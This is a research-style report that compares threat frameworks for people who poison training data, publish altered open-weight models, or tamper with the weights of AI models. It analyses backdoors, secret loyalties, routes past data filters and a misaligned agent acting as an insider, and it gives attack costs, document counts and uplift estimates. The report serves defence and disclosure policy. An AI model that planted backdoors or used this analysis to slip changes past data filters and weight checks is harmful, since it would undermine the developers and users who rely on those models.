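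RAND's nearest category to an AI agent working alone is the insider at OC3, who has significant access and few resources. The match is close enough to be useful because limiting access and requiring a second person's approval work on agents as well as on staff, although background checks and the threat of prosecution don't work on agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do discuss AI systems, but as a route for attacks and leaks. For example, a coding assistant might show an employee secrets from a project that the employee isn't allowed to see. ATLAS could record what an agent did, but it is unclear whether an agent would count as the "threat actor" that its highest maturity grade requires. Zhang's grades for money and organisation can describe an agent working alone, but the grade for technical sophistication is written for a person using a model.

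Apruzzese and colleagues suggest listing which components an attacker can read and which it can write to. This approach needs no change to account for AI systems, because it works equally well for an engineer, a thief or a coding agent. It does not cover why any of them would attack.

Companies may end up assessing agents and people separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment in the company's models as one threat. It argues that those models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility that these capabilities were underestimated as a limitation. It separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The two risks overlap when a person tampers with an agent that then helps train the next model, because the agent would have the access and the person would have supplied the motive.

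## Who could carry out the same four attacks, according to each framework?

The frameworks often disagree about who could carry out a given attack, and they differ most over an employee who alters training data. RAND's scale ranks that person with a group of ten professional criminals, while the employee looks almost the same as a hobbyist on Zhang's six attributes. Some of the disagreement arises because most of the frameworks don't separate being able to attempt an attack from being likely to succeed.

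Four attacks bring out the differences:

- Web text: an outsider places text on the public web, hoping that a leading developer will train on it.
- Altered copy: someone publishes a changed copy of an open-weight model for others to download.
- Employee: someone who works for a leading developer alters its post-training data.
- Break-in: an outside group gets into a developer's systems and replaces or retrains the weights.

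Nobody has published a comparison of these attacks under all the frameworks. An asterisk in the table marks an assignment that no source makes, so those entries are illustrative. The letters in the profiles stand for Zhang's attributes: technical sophistication (S), knowledge of hacking (P), organisation (C), infrastructure (I), money (F) and time (T). Zhang allows a range of grades when an attacker's abilities are uncertain.

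| | Web text | Altered copy | Employee | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest RAND level to attempt it | OC1* | OC1* | OC3 | OC3* |
| Lowest RAND level with a fair chance of a useful result | Unclear, perhaps OC3* | OC1 against whoever downloads it, OC3 against a chosen company* | OC3, with skill in training models* | OC4* |
| Main ATLAS technique and its grade | Poison Training Data (realized) | Publish Poisoned Models (realized) | Poison Training Data (realized) | Poison AI Model (demonstrated) |
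| NIST capability | Training data control | Model control | Training data control | Model control, perhaps source code control* |
| NIST knowledge | Black-box* | Grey-box* | Grey-box or white-box* | Black-box at first, then grey-box or white-box* |
| Profile of a minimal attacker | S1, P1, C1, I1, F1, T1–T5* | S2–S4, P1, C1, I1, F1, T2* | S1–S4, P1, C1, I2, F1, T2–T4* | S4, P4, C2–C3, I3, F3, T4–T5* |
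| Actors with a motive | Terrorist groups, states, activists*, people who want notoriety* | States*, criminals*, people who want notoriety* | Insiders with a grievance, an ideology or a foreign recruiter | States, hackers-for-hire* |

### Text on the public web

Anyone can put text on the web, so an attempt needs no more than OC1. RAND's definition of OC1, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, includes experienced hackers who make completely untargeted "spray and pray" attacks. Banerjee and Aarne use the same phrase for poisoning web text. RAND had ordinary hacking in mind, but in both cases each attempt takes few resources and the attacker can't choose whom it affects.

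The level is low because an attempt takes few resources. The chance of success depends heavily on the aim. In the laboratory, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish, but the best result for a harmful agent took around 500,000. Getting 500,000 documents into a training set through comments on other people's pages would mean trying about 370 million pages, at the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. An attacker with their own websites would need to publish about 13 million documents, if filters removed them at the same rate as comments. Work on that scale takes an organisation, so the table's suggested level for a useful result is OC3. The estimate is very rough because it combines two unrelated experiments.

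More resources let an attacker publish more poisoned text, but they don't give the attacker precise control over what the model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne doubt whether anyone could use web text to give a model a sophisticated secret loyalty, since that may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows. The developer's filter also matters as much as the attacker's budget. By their calculation, an attacker has to publish 29 million tokens if the filter catches 99% of poisoned text, and about ten times as many, 287 million, if it catches 99.9%.

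A very large number of people can make the attempt, but each has a poor chance of success, and they all face the same filters and post-training. If those reliably remove a certain kind of poison, everyone who uses it fails, however many people try. If the results were instead independent, 1,000 people with a 0.1% chance each would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

A well-resourced attacker can improve the odds of an attack through web text by first breaking into the company to learn how its data filters work, instead of guessing. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal engineers' passwords, study the filters, and then fill public code repositories with text that gets past them. They never change anything inside the company. Posting the text still costs little, but the preparation would probably take an OC4 operation.

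NIST's capabilities raise a different difficulty, because the same web page can give an attacker two of them. Vassilev and colleagues' list for generative AI includes "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a finished model reads while it works. A poisoned page gives its author training data control if a developer trains on it, and resource control if a chatbot looks it up. Only training data control is tampering with the model. The uncertainty over DeepSeek R1 is partly about whether the model was trained on a poisoned page or looked one up.

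### An altered copy of an open-weight model

An amateur could also publish an altered copy. RAND's scale doesn't officially apply, because the study of model weights excluded openly released models, but one person can fine-tune a small model in a few days for well under $1,000. The skill grade is debatable because S4 covers both beginners and experts at fine-tuning. Someone who only edits the instructions packaged with the model might be an S2.

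By RAND's 2024 scores, an amateur is unlikely to get a particular company to download the copy, but an OC3 group probably can. The 2026 scores are less reassuring about amateurs. The attack is easier than either set of scores indicates if the attacker doesn't care who downloads the copy.

Getting attention for a copy may be easier than it seems. Vectra AI describes a Hugging Face model repository, documented by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, that reached number one on the site's trending list in May 2026 while carrying a program that steals information. But the repository delivered malware, which MITRE covers in *AI Artifacts*, and did not depend on changing the model's answers. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* explicitly includes a poisoned variant of an existing open-source model, but its "realized" grade may be based on malware alone.

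Changing a model's behaviour has one advantage over planting malware, because the change can survive the victim's own modifications to the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by downstream users. The attacker counts as grey-box in the table because they usually lack the training data.

The motives in this column are the least certain in the table. Banerjee and Aarne limit their analysis to the most advanced models at major developers and don't discuss altered copies. A state might use an altered copy to reach a particular group of users, and somebody who wants notoriety might use one to embarrass the original developer. Criminals have a clear motive to spread malware through altered copies but a much weaker motive to change what the model says.

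### An employee who alters post-training data

The employee is rated OC3 because RAND's definition of that level names disgruntled employees. Judged only by the people, time and money it requires, the same attack would be OC1. The OC3 rating correctly reflects how worried a developer should be, but it overstates the people and money the attack takes.

Zhang's attributes give the opposite impression. The minimal employee differs from the minimal web poisoner mainly in infrastructure, where the employee is I2 and the poisoner is I1. That one step represents nearly all the difference between a person who can put examples directly into the training set and a stranger who hopes that a developer will pick up some text. Zhang warns that no single grade should determine an attacker's overall risk, which is sensible for the misuse of a finished model. For tampering, however, the infrastructure grade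 matters more than the other five together.

The skill grade runs from S1 to S4 because employees who handle training data don't necessarily know how to train models. A data manager could easily damage a dataset but might struggle to plant a behaviour that lasts. Employees' knowledge also varies, since a large company may not let any one person see all the training data, the model's design and its settings.

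The employee also has to get past colleagues, but reviewing the data may not stop the attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called *Phantom Transfer*, in which an AI reviewer failed to filter out poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it produced. An employee might also weaken the filter by replacing it or tampering with the data used to train it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples to see whether the filter still removes them.

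ATLAS fits this case poorly because MITRE's earlier definition of training data poisoning has the attacker either compromise a supplier or first gain access to the system, and an employee already has access. The technique has the top grade for evidence, but that grade covers every kind of attacker, and no public case of an employee secretly planting a behaviour in a leading language model has been confirmed. The nearest precedent is the case of the intern whom ByteDance accused of disrupting a training project.

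### A break-in that changes the weights

A break-in is the closest of these attacks to theft, so RAND's scale fits it best. Like a thief, the group has to get into the network, gain more privileges and reach the systems that hold the weights. There is also a precedent for intruders gaining write access. RAND cites a 2010 article in *Wired* reporting that the hackers who breached Google could alter source code.

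OC3 is the lowest plausible level partly because of the cost of retraining a stolen copy. A model with five trillion weights, the size that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a leading model, takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The group would need 125 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Renting those chips for a week at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost $52,500, and training would require more chips because it needs extra memory. This is well beyond OC2's $10,000 budget but affordable at OC3. The group could avoid the rental cost by using the developer's own chips, but someone would be more likely to notice.

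The group probably needs to be at OC4 to have a fair chance of success, because it has more to do than a group that only steals the weights. After reaching the weights, it has to train a behaviour into the model without visibly damaging it, put the altered model where the developer will use it, and get it through the developer's tests. It also needs people who can train models, a skill that RAND's levels don't cover.

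A thief who has copied the weights keeps them even if the company finds out the next day, but a tamperer loses almost everything on discovery because the developer can go back to a clean copy. The change therefore has to stay hidden until users rely on the model. Zhang cites figures from the security company Mandiant that suggest this is hard. In 2025, half of the intrusions Mandiant studied lasted no more than 14 days before detection, and only about 12% lasted more than six months. These figures cover intrusions of every kind, and a skilled group might replace the weights and leave, but the altered model would remain as evidence.

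According to MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*, changing a model's weights gives the attacker a lasting effect on the system, but the effect lasts only while the developer keeps using the altered weights. NIST's list for generative AI includes model control, but source code control appears only in its list for predictive AI. Classifying a group that changed a language model's training code would therefore require an entry from the predictive AI list, even though language models are generative.

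### Checksums and signed checkpoints

A developer can make it much harder to replace the weights by recording a hash of the approved checkpoint and checking that it still matches before loading the model. Changing even one weight changes the hash.

This fails if the intruder can also change the recorded hash. The developer can address that problem by signing the hash with a secret key held on a separate system. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. An intruder who can write to the weights would also have to steal the key or trick someone into signing the wrong file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints at each stage of development and requiring several people to approve a release, so that an intruder can't approve one with a single stolen account.

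The developer also has to check the model after release, since an intruder could replace it on the machines that serve users. Banerjee and Aarne suggest repeating the check periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, an intruder who controlled the server could make it report the approved hash while running a different model. They also warn that an attacker could replace the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), and a check of the weights wouldn't reveal this.

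Training is the hardest stage to protect because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A developer could save the weights, data and settings at each step, but if a run had 100,000 steps and each copy took 10 terabytes, the weights alone would fill a million terabytes. Auditors could instead repeat part of the run and compare the results. However, training usually isn't exactly repeatable, and a hash mismatch wouldn't show whether the cause was a harmless rounding difference or a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training runs that auditors can reproduce exactly.

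Signatures therefore protect much better against replacement than against retraining. A signature confirms that the file is the one somebody approved, but not that the approved model is clean. If an employee poisons the data, or an intruder alters the training run before the final checkpoint, the developer will sign the compromised model.

The same limit applies to web text. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of datasets made up of web addresses also publish hashes of the pages, so that developers can detect if someone has since bought a domain and changed its content. The hashes reveal later changes, but not poisoned text that was already on a page when the publisher recorded its hash. A hash from the original developer lets users confirm that they have the original rather than an altered copy. It doesn't help people who deliberately download a modified version, because they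 expect the hash to differ.

### Which attacks the frameworks treat as the same

RAND's levels and NIST's capabilities each divide the four attacks into two pairs, but they choose different pairs:

| | Training data control | Model control |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt possible at OC1 | Web text | Altered copy |
| Attempt takes OC3 | Employee | Break-in |

RAND's scale separates attacks that need access to a company from attacks that don't, but it doesn't identify what the attacker changes. NIST's list classifies attacks by what the attacker changes, so somebody who edits a downloaded copy of a model and somebody who edits the developer's own weights both have "model control", even if the developer has millions of users. Together, the two frameworks distinguish all four attacks.

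Some ATLAS categories overlap. *Poison AI Model* includes training a model on poisoned data, so a successful web-text or employee attack fits both that entry and *Poison Training Data*. MITRE grades *Poison AI Model* "demonstrated" and *Poison Training Data* "realized", so the same successful attack can have two different evidence grades.

### Scoring the frameworks

The table below scores how well each framework covers the five things that a grading of tamperers should include. A score of 0 means the framework omits the subject or has nothing usable on it for tampering, 1 means it covers part of the subject, and 2 means it covers most of it. The scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several of them by a point.

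| Framework | Access | Skill | Resources | Motive | Evidence of use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| NIST's taxonomy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Zhang's attributes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Banerjee and Aarne's actor list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

RAND gets one point for evidence because its researchers looked for real cases of each attack, but they covered only attacks that help a thief. NIST's taxonomy discusses real poisoning attacks but doesn't grade the evidence. It gets full marks for access, despite the problem with model control, because it lists what an attacker can change more clearly than any other framework. Zhang gets full marks for skill because only Zhang's grades include the ability to train models, although S4 is too broad.

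When each pair is given the better of its two scores on each subject, Zhang's attributes and the actor list come first, with 8 points out of 10. For the employee, the actor list covers motives and direct access to training data, and Zhang's grades can be used to judge whether this person could make a behaviour last. Five other pairs score 7. If Zhang's score for skill were 1, the best pair would tie with three others. RAND and NIST together separate the four attacks neatly, but they score only 6 because neither covers motive.

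The best pair of frameworks is still weak on write access, which matters most for tampering. Adding the attacker capabilities NIST lists would largely fix this if the defender also recorded whose copy the attacker can change and how much of the data they can alter. Evidence of use would have to come from ATLAS's case studies.

Adding RAND's levels to the best pair doesn't raise its score, partly because Zhang drew on them for several attributes. The levels are still useful for choosing defences, which the scores don't cover, because RAND links each level to a detailed list of measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only the equivalent of SL2 for its research insights. The company could also set a separate target for integrity.

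## Which attackers gain most when a construction method is published?

Publishing a construction method most helps people who can already change a model's training but don't know how to make a hidden behaviour last. An intelligence service may be more dangerous but learn little from the paper, because it could have worked out the method on its own. The frameworks grade attackers by what they can do, so an attacker's grade is a poor guide to what they would gain from reading a particular result.

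### Calculating uplift

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from one added resource. AI assistance is one such resource, and a published method is another. For a published method:

U = P(success with the published method) − P(success without it).

Zhang describes a similar measure for new AI models, called marginal risk, which counts only the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do. Such comparisons can mislead unless everyone uses the same baseline, which is hard to agree on. The same problem arises with papers, since the 250-document study adds little for someone who has read the earlier poisoning research but much more for someone who hasn't.

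Success at tampering takes four things, each with its own probability:

- a: the attacker gets altered data or weights to a place where the developer will use them.
- m: the attacker has a method that works.
- s: the change survives filtering and later training.
- e: the resulting behaviour does something useful for the attacker.

If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked, the chance of success is a × m × s × e. If a paper supplies only the method, only m changes, so the uplift is a × s × e × (m after − m before). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

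| Attacker | a | m before | m after | s | e | Success before | Success after | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur who posts web text | 20% | 5% | 60% | 2% | 5% | 0.001% | 0.012% | 0.011 |
| Insider who handles training data | 90% | 30% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 5.4% | 14.4% | 9 |
| State service | 30% | 85% | 95% | 50% | 60% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 0.9 |

Publication raises the amateur's chance of success twelvefold, but only to about one in 8,000. One insider gains as much as roughly 800 amateurs combined. Publication also makes the insider more likely to succeed than the state, which had the better chance before.

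The insider gains so much because knowledge was the main thing they lacked. An engineer who trains models might start with m at 70%, in which case the uplift would be only 1.8 points. As with help from AI agents, the biggest gains go to contractors, data managers and others who have access but little skill at training models.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. For tampering with AI models, the zone depends on access as well as ability, since a talented student who can't get into a developer's training data gains almost nothing from a paper, even after understanding all of it.

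A paper can also raise s by showing which behaviours survive post-training. This would help states more than a basic recipe does. If such a result raised the state's s from 50% to 60%, its chance of success would rise by another 1.7 points, almost twice the gain from the method. So the experiments most useful to strong attackers are probably those that follow a backdoor through post-training, as Hu and colleagues did with their computer-operating agents.

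### Which methods are easiest to reuse

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tie an insight's value to its holder's computing power, data and engineers. They also describe an insight by six properties. Four affect how hard it is to protect: its complexity and size, how many people need access to it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished system. The other two affect its value to a thief: transferability, which is how easily it carries over to other models and tasks, and shelf life, which is how long it gives its holder an advantage.

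Anyone can read a published method, so access, location and observability no longer matter much. Published methods can still be sorted by the other three properties. RAND has not rated any of these methods, so the entries are judgements based on the experiments.

| Method | Complexity and size | Transferability | What would end its shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number of poisoned documents (Souly and colleagues) | Tiny: the main finding fits in a sentence | High for crude backdoors: it held at every model size tested | Filters that can find a few hundred documents in a huge corpus |
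| Fine-tuning on harmful examples (Bowen and colleagues) | Small: standard tools and a few thousand examples | Fairly high for open-weight models, but most GPT models tested did not learn the backdoor | Better checks on fine-tuning data and on downloaded models |
| Diluted poison (Clarke and colleagues) | Moderate: the clean data has to resemble the poison | Low: one version works only between copies of the same base model | A change of base model or data mixture |
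| Narrow secret loyalty (Lamerton and Roger) | Large: about 60,000 conversations | Unknown: tested in one model family | Routine monitoring of training data |

The first two methods would save an attacker little labour, because they take little work to carry out. They would give the attacker knowledge, which a researcher can't withhold when publishing the finding. By contrast, most of the work on the narrow loyalty went into the conversations, so anyone who read the paper without getting the data would have to generate and test a new set.

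Attack methods differ from RAND's secrets in several ways. A company's secret loses value when competitors learn it, but an attacker doesn't mind if other attackers know a method, only if developers do. Publication reveals the method to both groups at once, so the shelf life of a published attack has to mean the time until developers can block it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a thief who can't use an insight could sell it to somebody who can. Nobody will pay for a method that is free to read, but publication makes it easier to sell access because the buyer no longer needs to have the expertise already.

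The biggest difference is that a tamperer has to use the method on someone else's models, while a company with a stolen recipe uses it on its own. A tamperer therefore needs write access as well as the computing power, data and engineers on RAND's list. RAND also takes no position on which insights people should share, so its framework can help people describe a method but not decide whether to publish it.

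### The case for publishing

Souly and colleagues accept that their work could encourage people to try data poisoning. They say they published anyway because the attacks they used were already in the literature, others had already argued that poisoning was practical, and they had not shown an attack that survives realistic post-training. They also think it is important that defenders are not caught unprepared by attacks they had believed impossible.

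Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Anthropic thinks attackers were held back by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, not by ignorance of how many documents they needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page got in could always have made it longer to include more poisoned text.

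The argument about access is the stronger of the two, and it matches the amateur's row in the uplift table. It applies much better to outsiders than to insiders, who already have access. Moving second helps a developer only if inspection works. A few hundred documents are very hard to find in a corpus of trillions of tokens, and testers may never find the trigger.

Publication can still leave attackers worse off if it leads developers to improve their defences. In the formula, this happens when s falls by a larger factor than m rises. With the invented numbers, cancelling what each attacker gained from the paper would require developers to cut s by about 11% for the state, about 63% for the insider and 92% for the amateur, though the last figure matters little when the amateur's chance is so small. Publication is thus easier to justify when the feared attacker is a state that would have found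 the method anyway than when it is a contractor, especially if developers respond with a better filter for web text, which does nothing about private post-training data.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the chance that someone else would soon publish the same result, and should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise every team can truthfully say that its own paper adds little, even though the papers together add a great deal.

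### The case for holding back

Researchers can publish only part of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe list what they could release, from basic results through detailed results, code and datasets to trained models and easy-to-use tools. The later items save the most work for people with the least skill, so withholding them mainly hinders weak attackers. It also hinders weak defenders, such as a small company that wants to test its own filter. The effect may be only temporary, because a paper without code often prompts others to write some.

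This dispute goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model, partly to show that the delay was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could prepare defences. The team published the code and dataset, but for several months researchers had to email them for the largest versions of the model. Shevlane and Dafoe found that advocates of openness had borrowed heavily from debates about software flaws without checking whether the same conditions held for AI.

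Teams that build compromised models have differed in how much they publish. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data, but their paper describes how they made the poisoned documents, which are simple enough that a reader hardly needs the originals. The code and data would save an attacker some work but teach very little. Lamerton and Roger print their training settings and sample conversations, and replace the politician's name with a letter. This protects the politician more than it hinders an imitator, who would choose a different politician anyway. A researcher who helped write the research agenda on secret loyalties suggested going further, by publishing what researchers learn from such models but not how they made them. That would do more to slow an imitator, but it would also make the results harder for other researchers to check.

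Withholding the recipe doesn't remove all the risk, because research on defences can help attackers too. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their models, and none revealed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured. An AI monitor that read the training data, however, could pick out poisoned conversations. A developer can conclude that checking the data is more important than questioning the finished model, but an attacker can conclude the same and concentrate on getting past the data check. Shevlane and Dafoe include the chance that defensive research will help attackers among the things to weigh before publishing. In this case, publication probably helps defenders more, because it shows them that one of their tests doesn't work.

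### How often attackers use published software flaws

Security researchers have published software flaws for decades, and attackers use only a small share of them. The security company VulnCheck found new evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). That is equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws disclosed in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed that year, and KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the share was still about 1.4%.

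The percentage is not quite the chance that attackers will use a new flaw, because some of the 495 flaws are from earlier years and attackers may take months or years to start using one.

Attack code is published for far more flaws than attackers actually use. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 pieces of attack code for over 10,000 of the flaws disclosed in 2025, but attackers had used only 1% of that year's flaws by the end of the year. About 48,000 flaws were disclosed in 2025, so attackers used roughly 480. Even if all 480 had public code, that is fewer than one in 20 of the flaws with public code. Some of the code was AI-generated, and much of that was fake or didn't work.

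Published code still seems to make a difference. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 study with Kenna Security, covers flaws disclosed from 2017 to 2020. Public attack code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore used 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the rest. Part of the gap must exist because people write code for the flaws most worth attacking. But attacks also began 98 days earlier on average when code came out before the patch, and organisations took 63 days to fix the flaw instead of 53. The slower fixes count against the idea that publishing an attack makes defenders hurry.

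Newer evidence is more favorable to disclosure. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large US companies that got early access to an Anthropic model good at finding flaws. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology companies without access, and the number of flaws that attackers used did not rise. The US companies were mostly reporting flaws in their own products and took no longer than before to fix them. This is very different from releasing attack code before a fix exists. Together, the two studies suggest that disclosure is fairly safe when a fix comes with it.

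AI may be making it easier to turn a description into working code. *Google* (Greig, 2026) quotes a Google analyst who thinks attackers may be using AI to turn fixes, disclosure notices and sample code into attacks. If so, withholding code will give less protection than it used to, for construction methods as well as software flaws.

### Why the 1.4% does not carry over

The 1.4% rate at which attackers use software flaws doesn't predict what share of published construction methods they will use. Software attackers choose from tens of thousands of new flaws a year, so most go unused however dangerous they are. There are only a few construction methods, and one method may work on many models. If there were 50, 1.4% would be less than one method, yet a single method that worked on a popular model could do more harm than hundreds of minor software flaws.

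Records of software attacks and of tampering with AI models aren't comparable. Companies such as VulnCheck run vulnerable machines as bait to catch attacks on software flaws, but nobody has an equivalent for hidden backdoors in models, so any measured rate of tampering would probably be too low.

But the need for access could make the true rate of use lower for construction methods than for software flaws, at least among outsiders. Many software flaws are in products that anyone can reach over the internet, such as website software, which accounted for a third of the flaws in Garrity's count. An attacker can use a construction method against a developer's model only after getting something into its training.

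The other big difference is how easily the flaw can be fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosure works well for software because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. They contrast this with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Data poisoning is somewhere between the two. A developer who reads about a new method can improve the filters before training the next model, but this doesn't fix models already trained on poisoned data. Those may need retraining, and people who downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old copy.
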